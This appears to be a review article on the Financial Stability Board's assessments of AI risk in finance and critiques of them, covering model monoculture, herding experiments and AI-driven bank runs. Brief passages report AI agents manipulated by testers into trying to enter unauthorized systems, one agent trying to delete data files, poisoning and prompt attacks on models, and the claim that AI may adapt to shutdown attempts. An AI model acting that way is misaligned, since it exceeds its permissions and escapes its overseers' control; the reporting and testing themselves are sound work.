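# Reception and critiques of the Financial Stability Board's assessments of AI risk

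## What the Financial Stability Board has said about AI

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that monitors the global financial system and recommends policies to the authorities that regulate it. The G20, a group of large economies, created it in 2009, after the global financial crisis. According to the FSB (2026), its members come from 24 countries and jurisdictions, each represented by the authorities that look after the stability of its financial system. It also counts as members some international financial institutions, committees of experts from central banks, and groups of regulators that each cover one sector. It keeps in touch with about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups. Its secretariat is in Basel, and its chair is Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England.

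None of these members has to do what the FSB recommends. The FSB prints a notice at the front of its reports that its activities "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations". A recommendation takes effect only when a national authority writes it into its own rules or supervision, or when a firm decides to follow it. The FSB publishes reviews of how well its members have followed its recommendations, such as one in October 2026 on public backstops for failing banks. These reviews put some pressure on members that lag behind, but the FSB cannot penalize them.

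The Financial Stability Board focuses on systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer provide credit, payments and other basic services. Regulators use microprudential rules to keep each financial firm sound and macroprudential tools to keep the whole system stable. Suppose bond prices fall and a bank sells its bonds to limit its losses. A microprudential supervisor has good reason to approve. But if all the large banks sell on the same day, prices fall further, each bank's losses grow, and banks may sharply cut lending even though each acted prudently. A macroprudential authority tries to prevent this, for instance by making banks build up extra capital in booms so that they can absorb losses in a slump without selling, or by running stress tests on the whole system at once.

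### The reports of 2017 and 2024

The FSB published its first report on AI and machine learning in financial services in November 2017 and revisited the main points in that report's successor, *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In 2017, the FSB found that firms were using AI to assess borrowers, automate conversations with customers, allocate capital, check their own models, trade, manage portfolios and comply with regulation. Supervisors had also begun to use it. Profit, competition and regulation drove firms to adopt it. The 2017 finding that matters most for the later debate is that a shock to a part of the financial sector that relies on the same models and data could affect that part as if it were a single institution.

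The FSB published its second report on 14 November 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT brought generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to a wide public. The FSB drew on its members' experience, existing research and meetings with industry, and concluded that adoption had accelerated notably. Firms used AI mostly for internal operations and compliance, and seldom to create new sources of revenue.

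Data on AI adoption were scarce. In surveys by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the share of responding firms that used machine learning rose from 67% in 2019 to 72% in 2022. But more than half of the firms approached did not reply, and large firms were over-represented among those that did. A US survey of the whole economy found that 4.7% of firms used at least one AI-related technology in June 2024, with a somewhat higher share in finance. The FSB treated the shortage of data as a problem in its own right because authorities cannot easily watch for weaknesses without good data.

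The FSB's main finding was that AI could amplify four "vulnerabilities" and so raise systemic risk. The FSB defines a vulnerability as a feature of the financial system that reflects a build-up of imbalances and may lead to disruption when a shock hits. By listing one, it identifies a weak spot but does not predict that a crisis will start there. The FSB added that none of the four was unique to AI.

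One of the FSB's concerns is dependence on third parties, meaning outside suppliers. Financial firms that use AI rely on specialised chips, cloud computing and models that technology companies have already trained. A few companies dominate the markets for chips and cloud services, and some companies supply several of these products. The FSB thought some concentration was difficult to avoid because such businesses grow more efficient with size. How much this concentration mattered to the financial system would depend on how widely AI spread through finance, how critical the services became, and how easily a firm could replace its supplier.

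On cyber risk, the FSB expected generative AI to help criminals write malicious software and impersonate people. Attackers can also target firms' own AI systems, by tampering with a model's training data or by giving a working model instructions that make it disclose confidential information. The FSB thought attackers might gain more than defenders in the near term, because firms and regulators were adopting the technology more cautiously. It also cited a survey of central banks' cyber experts in which a majority expected generative AI to bring more security benefits than risks.

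The FSB grouped model risk with data quality and governance. Model risk is the danger of relying on a model that is wrong, and it grows when a firm cannot explain how the model reaches its results or find out what data went into it. The FSB saw this danger mainly in firms without robust internal controls. Besides the four vulnerabilities, the FSB mentioned fraud, disinformation and "misaligned" systems, meaning ones that do not stay within legal, regulatory and ethical limits.

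### Market correlations and existing rules in the 2024 report

The remaining vulnerability, market correlations, is the one that critics discuss most. The argument begins with the possibility that most firms come to rely on the same few AI models or data sources, a state known as model monoculture. The FSB gave four reasons why they might:

- Firms may imitate one another's choice of models and data. The FSB called this herding behaviour, which is narrower than the sense of "herding" in most of the debate: many firms taking the same action at the same time, for whatever reason.
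- A supplier's model may improve as more people use it, which attracts still more users.
- Only a few models and data sources may perform well enough to be worth choosing.
- Developers may not disclose their training data, so that firms lean on the same sources without knowing it.

Models trained on similar data are more likely to make similar predictions. In trading and portfolio management, the FSB wrote, correlated approaches can amplify volatility, worsen liquidity shortages in a downturn and make flash crashes (sudden, very fast falls in price) more likely. It extended the argument to lending and insurance pricing, repeating its 2017 point about a segment of the industry behaving like a single institution. It also observed that models calibrated to similar risk-management standards can make firms' risk assessments more alike and so worsen procyclicality (behaviour that strengthens booms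 and deepens falls).

The Financial Stability Board discussed large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, separately. Most have the same underlying architecture, and many learn at least partly from the same text collected from the web. A bank that adapts one with its own data is still building on a model that a technology company trained. AI-generated text may also end up in later training data and make the models more alike.

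The FSB said the extent to which language models made markets move together would depend on how firms used them. It did not conclude that this was already happening. Wide use of the models to develop investment strategies, inform risk management and build new AI applications "could significantly increase correlation-related vulnerabilities", but the effect was "likely to be minimal" if firms mainly used them to draft documents, train employees and look up information.

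The FSB said automation could worsen financial stress. Its examples included corporate treasuries whose semi-automated systems move deposits in response to news about a bank, and payment systems that work at high speed around the clock. "Kill switches" on automated systems are meant as a safety measure, but they could also deepen the stress if many firms used them at the same time.

The FSB also said that AI could reduce correlations by making markets more diverse, if it let investment firms build truly customised strategies or lowered the barriers for new participants. Authorities and exchanges had responded to earlier waves of automation with transparency requirements and with circuit breakers, which interrupt trading when prices move too sharply. The FSB said these measures "could help", but that authorities would also need better data and more consistent monitoring because correlations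 arise across firms.

The FSB said that existing financial policy frameworks already "address many of the vulnerabilities" that come with firms' use of AI. For example, microprudential authorities in many jurisdictions expect firms to vet vendors, keep inventories of them and assess their risks periodically. The FSB's 2023 toolkit adds methods for identifying suppliers on which the whole financial system depends. However, the FSB also said that "more work may be needed to ensure that these frameworks are sufficiently comprehensive".

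The FSB wrote that it, the standard-setting bodies and national authorities "may wish to" consider how to fill the gaps in data, assess whether current regulation and supervision deal adequately with the vulnerabilities at home and internationally, and consider how to strengthen their own capacity to oversee AI. The FSB (2024) used slightly firmer language in the press release, which said the report "calls on" these bodies to do the same things. It did not propose a new rule or set a deadline in either document.

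### Monitoring, sound practices and frontier AI

The next report addressed the shortage of data. South Africa, which held the G20 presidency, had asked the FSB how authorities could monitor AI adoption and related vulnerabilities. The FSB replied on 10 October 2025 with *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Its central finding was that monitoring was "still at an early stage".

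The evidence came largely from a survey of FSB members in early 2025, which drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collected some data on AI adoption, most often by surveying firms. They had no common definition of AI, and a few had no definition at all. Firms could usually choose whether to answer, and most supervisors collected data at irregular intervals. Just over half of those collecting data published any aggregate results.

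Authorities found vulnerabilities harder to track than adoption, and market correlations were among the vulnerabilities they monitored least. Only a few responding authorities collected any data on correlations, such as by watching for patterns in AI-driven decisions or signs of correlated market movements. A few asked firms to rank the systemic risk from herding and from common data and models against other AI risks. Many more asked about outside suppliers or how firms govern their models.

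To improve on this, the FSB proposed a range of indicators, including direct measures and proxies. It conceded that matching indicators to particular vulnerabilities "remains challenging". Its case study of the generative AI supply chain suggested ways to assess how critical a supplier is, how concentrated its market is and how easily firms could replace it. At the time, firms seemed to make only limited use of generative AI in critical functions. The FSB encouraged national authorities to use the indicators, work more closely with the firms they regulate and share data with other domestic authorities. It said that it and the standard setters should support cross-border cooperation and make definitions and indicators more consistent "where feasible".

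In 2026 the FSB shifted its focus from authorities to firms. On 10 June it opened a consultation on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a "menu" of 12 voluntary practices for all types of financial institutions. Its premise was that firms were adopting AI rapidly and that managing the risks well would also reduce risks to financial stability.

Practices 1 to 4 cover the whole organisation: board direction and oversight, clear accountability, a framework for managing AI risk, and the capacity to adapt as the technology changes. Practices 5 to 10 apply to each use of AI throughout its life. A firm should assess how much the use matters and what could go wrong, choose a suitable model, and manage the data. It should also understand how far it can explain the results, test and monitor performance, and keep human oversight in proportion to the risk.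 Practice 11 covers cyber and technology risk, and Practice 12 covers outside suppliers, including the risk of concentration among them.

The FSB "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to the practices. It also wrote that it did not intend them to establish an international standard, prescribe an approach or influence a firm's choice of technology. Smaller firms and less risky uses, it said, might need only some of them. Comments were due by 22 July. The FSB (2026) later published the replies, which came from banking and insurance associations, AI companies, individuals and others.

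This exercise largely did not cover frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB said the practices were not developed to address the risks of such models, although some would help. The consultation did include the misuse of models that can find and exploit security flaws on their own among cyber risks.

Bailey wrote about frontier AI in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting of 31 August and 1 September 2026. According to the FSB's summary of the letter (2026), he warned that frontier models may materially change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across markets. He asked governments and authorities to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of models as a priority. He stressed to financial firms the importance of being able to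 respond to and recover from an attack, and of resilience among the critical technology companies that serve them. The FSB said of its own plans only that it was looking at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise". Bailey also warned that optimism about AI, high share prices and growing leverage (investment with borrowed money) could together amplify a fall in the market.

Bailey presented the final practices to the G20 in a further letter on 12 October, and the FSB published them on 15 October. Basar (2026) reported in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that the FSB expects safe adoption of AI to remain an important part of its agenda next year. There are still 12 practices, and they remain voluntary, according to DIGIT's trade-press account, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). After the consultation, the FSB added material on documentation,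 transparency, outside suppliers and agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. In one case study, a large life insurer's testers found that they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

Critics disagree on three questions. The first is whether firms that use the same AI models would sell together in a crisis, as Gary Gensler, later chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in work that the FSB cites. The second is whether AI would make crises unfold too fast for macroprudential tools, the concern of the economist Jon Danielsson, whose work the FSB also cites. The third is whether the FSB's own response has been too slow and too weak, and the replies to its 2026 consultation are relevant to that charge.

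## Whether firms using the same AI models would sell together

Herding, model monoculture and third-party concentration (the dependence of many firms on a few outside suppliers) can each occur without the others, though this debate tends to treat them as one. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, by the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025), gives an example of herding in which small investors piled into GameStop shares in 2021 by following social trends. They needed no common model. Twenty banks could all use one language model to summarise contracts, which would be a monoculture, and never trade in the same direction because of it. If they instead ran 20 quite different trading models on one company's cloud, an outage there would stop them all at once but give none of them a reason to sell. So a regulator who makes firms use more suppliers may reduce the harm from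 outages and do nothing about joint selling.

### Gensler's argument

The best-known version of the warning comes from Gary Gensler, who developed it as a professor at MIT and repeated it as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), which he wrote with Lily Bailey, argued that wide use of deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most current AI, could make finance more uniform and interconnected, and could create gaps in regulation.

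They described five pathways, which Vereckey summarises in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*:

- **Data.** Models that learn from the same datasets are likely to make highly correlated predictions.
- **Model design.** Firms may lean on a few designs, much as they leaned on three credit-rating agencies before the crisis of 2008.
- **Regulation.** Lightly regulated start-ups may adopt deep learning first, so that risky activity moves to them.
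- **Algorithmic coordination.** Models at different firms may communicate, and supervisors may notice only afterwards.
- **User interfaces.** Standardised chatbots may steer many clients into or out of the same kind of asset.

By 2023 generative AI had, in Gensler's view, made all this more likely. His argument in *Isaac Newton to AI* (2023), a speech to the National Press Club in Washington, and in an interview with the Financial Times that October comes down to four steps:

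1. AI favours a few base models and data sources. It needs vast amounts of data and computing power, and a base model improves as other companies build applications on it and send data back.
2. Firms that rely on the same base model or data source get the same signal and make similar decisions.
3. Similar decisions make the financial system more fragile, so that AI could turn out to be central to a future crisis.
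4. Regulators who look at firms one at a time cannot deal with this. Most rules concern individual banks, funds and brokers, Gensler said in the interview, which Vice reported, whereas reliance on a common model is a "horizontal issue".

In the same interview Gensler said "I've raised this at the Financial Stability Board", according to Coinspeaker's *SEC Chair Gary Gensler Warns about Looming Financial Crisis Linked to AI*. He repeated the argument to fellow US regulators that December, in the SEC's *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023). Gensler was describing a problem and pressing the FSB to take it up. His remarks came before the FSB's November 2024 report, so they are not criticism of it.

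His own agency, the SEC, did not try to solve the problem either. The rule it proposed in 2023 on predictive analytics dealt with conflicts of interest, such as software that puts a broker's profit ahead of the client's interests. The SEC would not have learned from it how many brokers relied on the same model. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### A worked example

Suppose 20 firms each use a model that wrongly signals "sell" on 5% of days. An average of one firm a day sells by mistake whether or not the firms share a model, but sharing one makes the mistakes fall on the same days. If the errors are independent, ten or more firms sell by mistake on the same day about once in 90 million days. If all 20 firms share one model, they all sell together on 1 day in 20.

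Real firms would fall in between. A bank that gives the model its own client data may get a different answer from another bank. A pension fund that must keep a fixed share of its money in equities may have to buy when others sell. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a firm's own data, can also change the model's answers. A crude way to represent all three is to let each firm follow the shared model on randomly chosen days and, on the other days, follow an independent signal that is wrong as often as the model.

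| How often each firm follows the shared model | Chance that ten or more of the 20 sell by mistake on the same day |
|---|---|
| Never | About 1 in 90 million |
| A quarter of the time | About 1 in 550 |
| Half of the time | About 1 in 30 |
| Always | 1 in 20 |

Cutting reliance from total to half barely lowers the chance of a joint mistake, while cutting it to a quarter lowers the chance considerably. Even at a quarter, a joint mistake is about 160,000 times as likely as with independent models. The 5% figure is invented, and the example leaves out the size of the firms and the buyers on the other side, so it cannot show how likely a crash is.

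*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Ross, So and colleagues at MIT and Harvard (2026), shows that if *N* traders make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ². Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. The benefit of adding traders therefore depends on how large ρ is among the models that firms actually use.

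### How alike the models are

Gensler's prediction that a few base models would dominate has held up well. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026), an independent researcher, collects figures showing that one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot usage in September 2026 and that three providers took 88% of what businesses spent on models in 2025. These shares cover the whole economy, though, including a great deal of drafting and searching, which the FSB thought would have little effect on markets.

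To measure how similarly language models trade, Ross and colleagues gave seven of them 64 market scenarios that varied the asset's price relative to its value, its recent trend, its volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value, then compared what was left across all 21 pairs. The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more their remaining behaviour matched. Whether they came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such models would still leave about half of a single model's variance.

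The test covered only seven models, and the 21 pairs overlap because each model appears in six of them. But if the result holds, firms could end up close to a monoculture even if they buy from different suppliers. The problem would also get worse as models improve, and the models tested are already behind the best available.

Private information offers some protection. Kohli assumes that a client's personal circumstances account for 40% of the variation in AI agents' advice, and that the correlation between different companies' models is 0.48. At today's level of concentration among consumer chatbots, millions of clients would then behave like about two independent investors. Spreading them evenly over a very large number of providers would raise the figure only to 3.5. By Kohli's formula, personal circumstances would have to account for about 88% of the variation for the clients to behave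 like ten independent investors.

### Experiments on herding and collusion

Hansen and Lee seem at first to have found the opposite, but they tested for a narrower kind of herding, in which an investor disregards private information to follow the market. They reran an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had conducted with 32 financial professionals, replacing the professionals with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Participants trade one asset, which in the simplest version turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each participant gets a private signal of the asset's value that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or stay out.

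In the simplest version, the models followed their private signals in 61% of decisions, against 46% for the professionals. In a second version, the asset's value changed only some of the time. Traders who received a signal knew the value had changed, but the market maker, who sets the price, did not. The models followed their signals in 97% of decisions in this version, and the professionals in 51%. In the fuller results that Hansen and Lee (2026) presented under the same title, the professionals went with the crowd regardless of their signals in roughly 5% of decisions in one version and 6% in the other, while the models never did. The economists concluded that AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles.

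That finding depends on the instructions. In the second version, a trader can sometimes profit by following the crowd, because the market maker is unsure whether earlier traders knew anything and so adjusts the price too little after their trades. The models mostly did not do so. When the researchers added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions. Hansen and Lee treat this guidance as a substitute for the fine-tuning that a financial firm would probably do before letting a model trade, so the 47% figure is arguably more relevant.

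The experiment also has little bearing on Gensler's argument. He was worried about firms that receive the same signal, and here each trader had its own. A model that follows its own signal 97% of the time rarely copies other traders, but if many such models received the same signal, nearly all of them would make the same trade. Hansen and Lee say they did not study monoculture. Haoyang Liu, who discussed their paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, at a conference co-hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, noted that almost all the information available to AI is public, which makes it unclear what would count as a private signal.

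In a more worrying side experiment, Hansen and Lee marked good news in red and bad news in green, and the models traded in the wrong direction in 25% of decisions. The models had apparently learned the human colour convention from their training data. Several companies' models could easily share this kind of error.

Trading algorithms can also move together by colluding. Hansen and Lee cite simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which algorithms that learn by trial and error coordinated their trades and earned more than they would have under competition. In its reply to the FSB's 2026 consultation, the AI Standards Lab pointed to a similar result from Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which pricing algorithms learned independently and settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. So firms may still behave alike even if they use different vendors. The link to crashes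 is weaker, because traders who collude to protect their profits have no obvious reason to join a fire sale.

### From similar trades to a market-wide fall

Similar trades can steady a market if the traders are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Language models traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. When the models had sound information, the price stayed closer to the true value as their share of the market grew.

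The researchers then showed every model the same commentary in each round, claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. In an all-AI market, the price now deviated from the true value by five to seven times as much as it did with random traders alone. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. The test was severe because the commentary also told the models to trade on the lower figure, and real news seldom tells traders what to do. Still, the experiment shows that Gensler's argument requires the common signal to be wrong, or at least to push everyone further than the facts justify.

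Kohli's simulation casts doubt on a different step in the argument. He modelled AI agents that manage portfolios of 20 shares for many clients, using real US share returns from 1990 to 2022. When the agents held the same view, they mostly moved money from one share to another, which crowded particular shares but did not bring down the whole market. The worst market-wide falls were no deeper when one provider dominated. Automatic selling did deepen them, because many agents cut their holdings on the same day when volatility rose or a client's losses passed 15%. These falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with an older type of automated adviser that held identical views but reviewed each client about once a month.

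Spreading clients across more AI providers changed the worst falls by 0.2%. Varying the agents' selling rules, staggering their trades and limiting how much they could trade at once reduced the falls by 63%.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with this. It argues mathematically that a shared model creates a risk that adding more AI agents cannot dilute, and that authorities should limit dependence on any single model in advance. Lee is the same Federal Reserve economist who found that language models herd less than people. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and have not fitted the theory to market data. Kohli did use market data, but his agents make only modest adjustments around a fixed share of equities. This leaves little room for a shared model to move them all into cash, so his reassuring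 result may partly reflect how he designed the agents.

Gensler suggested that the crisis he predicted could come in just one part of the market. "Maybe it's in the mortgage market," he said, or in "some sector of the equity market". The American Action Forum's *Financial Stability and AI* quotes these remarks and dismisses them as "a bit much". Kohli's shared models produced crowding in individual shares, but his simulation has no sectors or mortgages, so it cannot show whether a shared model could bring down one part of the market.

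### The crypto crash of October 2025

In its reply to the FSB's consultation, the US campaign group Better Markets cited the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025 to show that lockstep selling by similar models was "not hypothetical". It said simultaneous sales by algorithms led to $19.3 billion of forced liquidations and wiped out about 1.6 million accounts within an hour.

The total is about right, but the timing and cause are doubtful. The trigger was President Trump's announcement of a new tariff on Chinese goods at 20:50 UTC on 10 October. Exchanges then liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in about 24 hours, according to Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*, and US shares fell the same day. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) attributes the severity to borrowed money, thin liquidity and the design of the exchanges.

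The selling was automatic, but it did not require AI. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10%. The exchange closes the position at around that point to avoid being left with the loss, and the sale pushes the price towards the level at which the next trader's position closes. If this is not enough, the exchange's last resort is auto-deleveraging, which means closing the positions of traders who are winning. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that exchanges do this under a rule published in advance. The exchange Hyperliquid closed about $2 billion of positions this way on 10 October, mostly within about five minutes, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026).

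People in the industry still disagree about why prices fell so far. CoinGecko reported nearly four months later that the largest exchanges were blaming one another, and that it was unclear whether the collapse of a dollar-linked token on Binance helped cause the crash or resulted from it. None of these explanations involves shared AI models. Some traders may well have used them, but Better Markets gave no evidence that they did. The crash is better evidence for Kohli's mechanism, in which similar automatic selling rules apply to many accounts, than for a monoculture of AI models.

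### The charge that the FSB understates correlation

Better Markets made a stronger argument in its criticism of the FSB's text. It granted that the 2026 consultation report mentioned herding and correlated outcomes, but objected that the FSB treated them mainly as a by-product of shared suppliers. It wanted the FSB to treat correlation between models and strategies as a major risk in its own right. MRV Associates, a consultancy, told the FSB that herding was the most important risk AI posed to financial stability and that the report treated it as "a footnote rather than a centerpiece". MRV asked for a separate section on herding that covered lending as well as trading, since banks with similar models might all cut credit at once.

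Both criticisms were of the consultation on sound practices, a document for individual firms. The charge is too strong if applied to the FSB's work as a whole. In 2024 the FSB named market correlations as one of its four main vulnerabilities and gave several reasons, besides shared suppliers, why firms' models might converge. It did not include that analysis in its advice to firms.

The experiments support the critics. If capable models from different companies behave alike, as Ross and colleagues found, then managing concentration among suppliers will not prevent correlated trading, and monitoring suppliers will not detect it. Yet the FSB reported in 2025 that authorities ask firms about their suppliers far more often than they collect data on correlations. In Kohli's simulated economies, the concentration of AI providers did not help forecast the worst bouts of selling, and the similarity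 of the agents' views was not much better. A measure based mainly on the agents' combined orders and public market returns accounted for 56% of the variation. No single firm could calculate this measure, because it requires order data from all of them.

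## Whether AI would make crises too fast for macroprudential tools

In Kohli's simulation, automatic selling did more damage than slower advisers with identical views, so speed itself may be a danger. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada base their theory of AI and financial crises largely on this danger. They worry less about trading for profit than about how banks manage their liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets they need to pay what they owe.

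### Run or stay

*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) starts from the premise that a bank seeks profit on most days and survival on rare bad ones. Danielsson (2026) puts the split at perhaps 999 days to one in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*.

When a shock arrives, a bank can stay and hold its assets or buy what others are selling cheaply. Or it can run, which means selling risky assets, calling in loans and withdrawing funding from other firms. Running is the better choice only if the shock becomes a crisis, and that depends largely on how many other banks run. Each bank therefore has more reason to run when others do, which is known as a strategic complementarity. Being late is also expensive. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit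 Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

AI systems can process news and signs of what other banks are doing much faster than people can. They are also likely to reach similar conclusions, as Gensler argued. They can influence each other without communicating, because one system's withdrawal moves prices and the others treat the movement as information.

If AI systems predict that others will stay in the market, they buy, and the shock fades before officials have to act. If they predict that others will run, each tries to get out first, and a crisis that used to take days or weeks takes minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to smooth out small shocks and amplify large ones.

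*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann 2025), first circulated as a draft (Danielsson 2024), gives the formal version of the argument. It treats AI as a "rational maximising agent", meaning a system that chooses the action that best serves its objective. Its game-theoretic model has a threshold beyond which joining a run becomes the better choice. Danielsson and Uthemann find that AI amplifies three old weaknesses (leverage, liquidity stress and opacity) through better information processing, common data, speed and strategic complementarities. The central bank is not a player in the model, so the claim that a poorly prepared central bank makes runs more likely rests on a verbal argument, though a simple game shows why it is plausible.

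### A game with two banks

Suppose two banks face a shock and must choose at the same moment. The invented numbers below are one bank's gain or loss.

| | The other bank stays | The other bank runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 2 | −10 |
| **Run** | 1 | −2 |

Both banks do best if both stay. But suppose one bank thinks the other will stay with probability *p*. Its average payoff is then 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) if it stays and *p* − 2(1 − *p*) if it runs. Staying is better only if *p* is above 8/9, or about 89%. A bank that thinks the other is 80% likely to stay should still run.

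If the central bank lends promptly to a bank that stayed while the other ran, that bank's loss falls from 10 to 4. Staying is then the better choice if *p* is above 2/3, so the bank with the 80% estimate stays. But if the loan has only an even chance of arriving in time, the expected loss is 7 and the threshold rises to 5/6, or about 83%. The same bank then runs again, even though the central bank offers the same loan, because the run is fast enough that the loan may arrive too late.

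If help cut the loss to 2, neither bank would have a reason to run, because staying would be at least as good whatever the other bank did. With less help, a run would still be possible if the banks were pessimistic enough about each other.

The payoffs in this game don't depend on AI, so two human treasurers would face the same choice. The game also has no outside buyers. In a large market, banks that disagree with the sellers can steady prices by buying from them, which is why Danielsson and Uthemann worry about banks using similar models as well as fast ones.

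### Wrong-way risk and shared blind spots

Danielsson and Uthemann use "wrong-way risk" for the danger that AI is least reliable when the decision matters most. AI has few crises to learn from, because a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, according to figures in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023). Each crisis also differs in detail from the last, partly because authorities fix whatever went wrong before. In 2008 the crucial data concerned subprime mortgages packaged into complex securities, but regulators understood that only afterwards. Meanwhile, AI performs well on ordinary days, and firms trust it with more tasks.

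This danger differs from the run in the game. When a bank's software correctly predicts that others will run, it is sensible for the bank to run too, and a credible offer of lending may change its choice. The same offer may have no effect if the bank runs for no good reason, as it may when its software wrongly assesses an unfamiliar shock.

Supervisors may not notice the mistake. Most authorities cannot build models as good as the leading companies', so those that want the best AI will probably buy from the same suppliers as the banks. Danielsson names the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model, as the exception. If banks and supervisors share a model, neither will see a weakness that it misses, and a supervisor may take agreement with the banks as confirmation that all is well. Danielsson and Uthemann had earlier proposed that authorities run several systems from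 different vendors, trained on different data. Ross and colleagues found that capable models behave alike even when they come from different companies, which makes that remedy look weaker.

### Simulated investors in a run

Experiments only partly support the idea that AI systems would converge quickly on one choice. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a simulated mutual fund. Some were Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, and others were language models, which reasoned from written instructions.

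The Q-learning investors all withdrew even when the fund was strong enough to survive everyone withdrawing. Staying invested sometimes left them with nothing, whereas withdrawing brought a small but certain return. Each bad experience made staying look worse, and once they always withdrew, they could not learn that they had been too cautious. The language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund's condition was middling, identical models given the same instructions formed different beliefs about one another, and their choices were hard to predict.

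So the type of AI matters a great deal, and "rational maximising agent" describes neither type well. The Q-learning investors coordinated on an outcome that was bad for all of them. They also did not respond to private signals about the fund's health, whereas such signals led the language models to act alike. A central bank's announcement would probably not calm a Q-learning system unless its training had included official support.

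Neither these simulations nor the theory shows how the systems that banks now use would behave. Danielsson wrote in *AI and financial stability* (December 2025) that people still made the decisions in many areas of finance, though firms were moving towards letting AI act while people supervised. His 2026 slides call bank treasuries, which manage liquidity, one of the largest users of AI in banks, but give no figures. For a crisis to last only minutes, firms would have to let AI move large sums without waiting for approval.

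The theory is also hard to test in advance. If AI absorbs small shocks, markets will look calmer, just as they would if AI simply made them safer. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that central banks could conclude from the calm that AI is "unambiguously stabilising".

### Five existing tools

The main opposing view comes from a scientific advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors the financial system as a whole. The committee's *AI and systemic risk* (2025) concludes that existing tools are "likely sufficient", although they may need recalibration. The committee based this on developments up to autumn 2025 and allowed that later advances might require an entirely new approach. Its conclusion holds better for some tools than for others.

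Capital buffers are already in place when a shock arrives, so it matters little how fast the crisis moves. A bank that can survive a large loss also has less reason to run. But capital does not supply cash or stop prices from falling when everyone sells. Danielsson (2026) argues in *The global financial system in 2026* that no buffer can protect against a large enough shock. He adds that capital rules based on risk estimates push banks towards similar estimates and similar trades. AI could also help a bank find forms of borrowing that the rules treat leniently, perhaps through derivatives. The ESRB committee would adjust capital requirements and let supervisors demand more capital from a bank that uses AI imprudently. These changes would strengthen individual banks but would not make them less alike.

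The committee's case is stronger on the related liquidity rules. Banks must hold enough liquid assets to cover an assumed outflow of money under stress, and Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that the assumptions will remain valid when AI manages liquidity. Regulators can change the assumptions, and were already considering it because depositors can now withdraw money so quickly online.

System-wide stress tests are the best suited of the five to finding correlation, because an authority can add up what many firms would do. In a 2024 exercise, the Bank of England let firms revise their strategies as the scenario unfolded. Danielsson describes it as an early version of the interactive testing he wants. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the Bank has since told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it is using scenario analysis and simulations,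 and that tests will focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs. The Bank rejected the committee's charge that its approach was "wait-and-see".

Such tests depend on accurate answers, but the actions a bank's managers expect to take in a crisis may differ from what its software would do. AI could also adjust a portfolio to pass a test without changing the underlying risk. A test cannot slow a run that has started, though it can help regulators decide where to set the other tools.

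Trading halts are automatic, so they can keep up with the traders. The ESRB committee says they reduce volatility once triggered, and suggests using them more widely and more often, probably with the help of AI. It warns that prices can become more volatile as they approach the trigger, and that badly designed halts could push trading abroad. Anand and colleagues also suggest trading halts.

Danielsson objects that AI systems "cannot simply be turned off", because firms depend on them and the systems may adapt to attempts at shutdown. This objection applies more to kill switches inside firms than to trading halts, since an exchange can refuse to match orders whatever the traders' software does. The larger limitation of trading halts is that they do not stop banks from withdrawing loans or depositors from moving their money. A halt also does not make the models respond differently from one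 another, so they may all sell again if nothing has changed when trading resumes.

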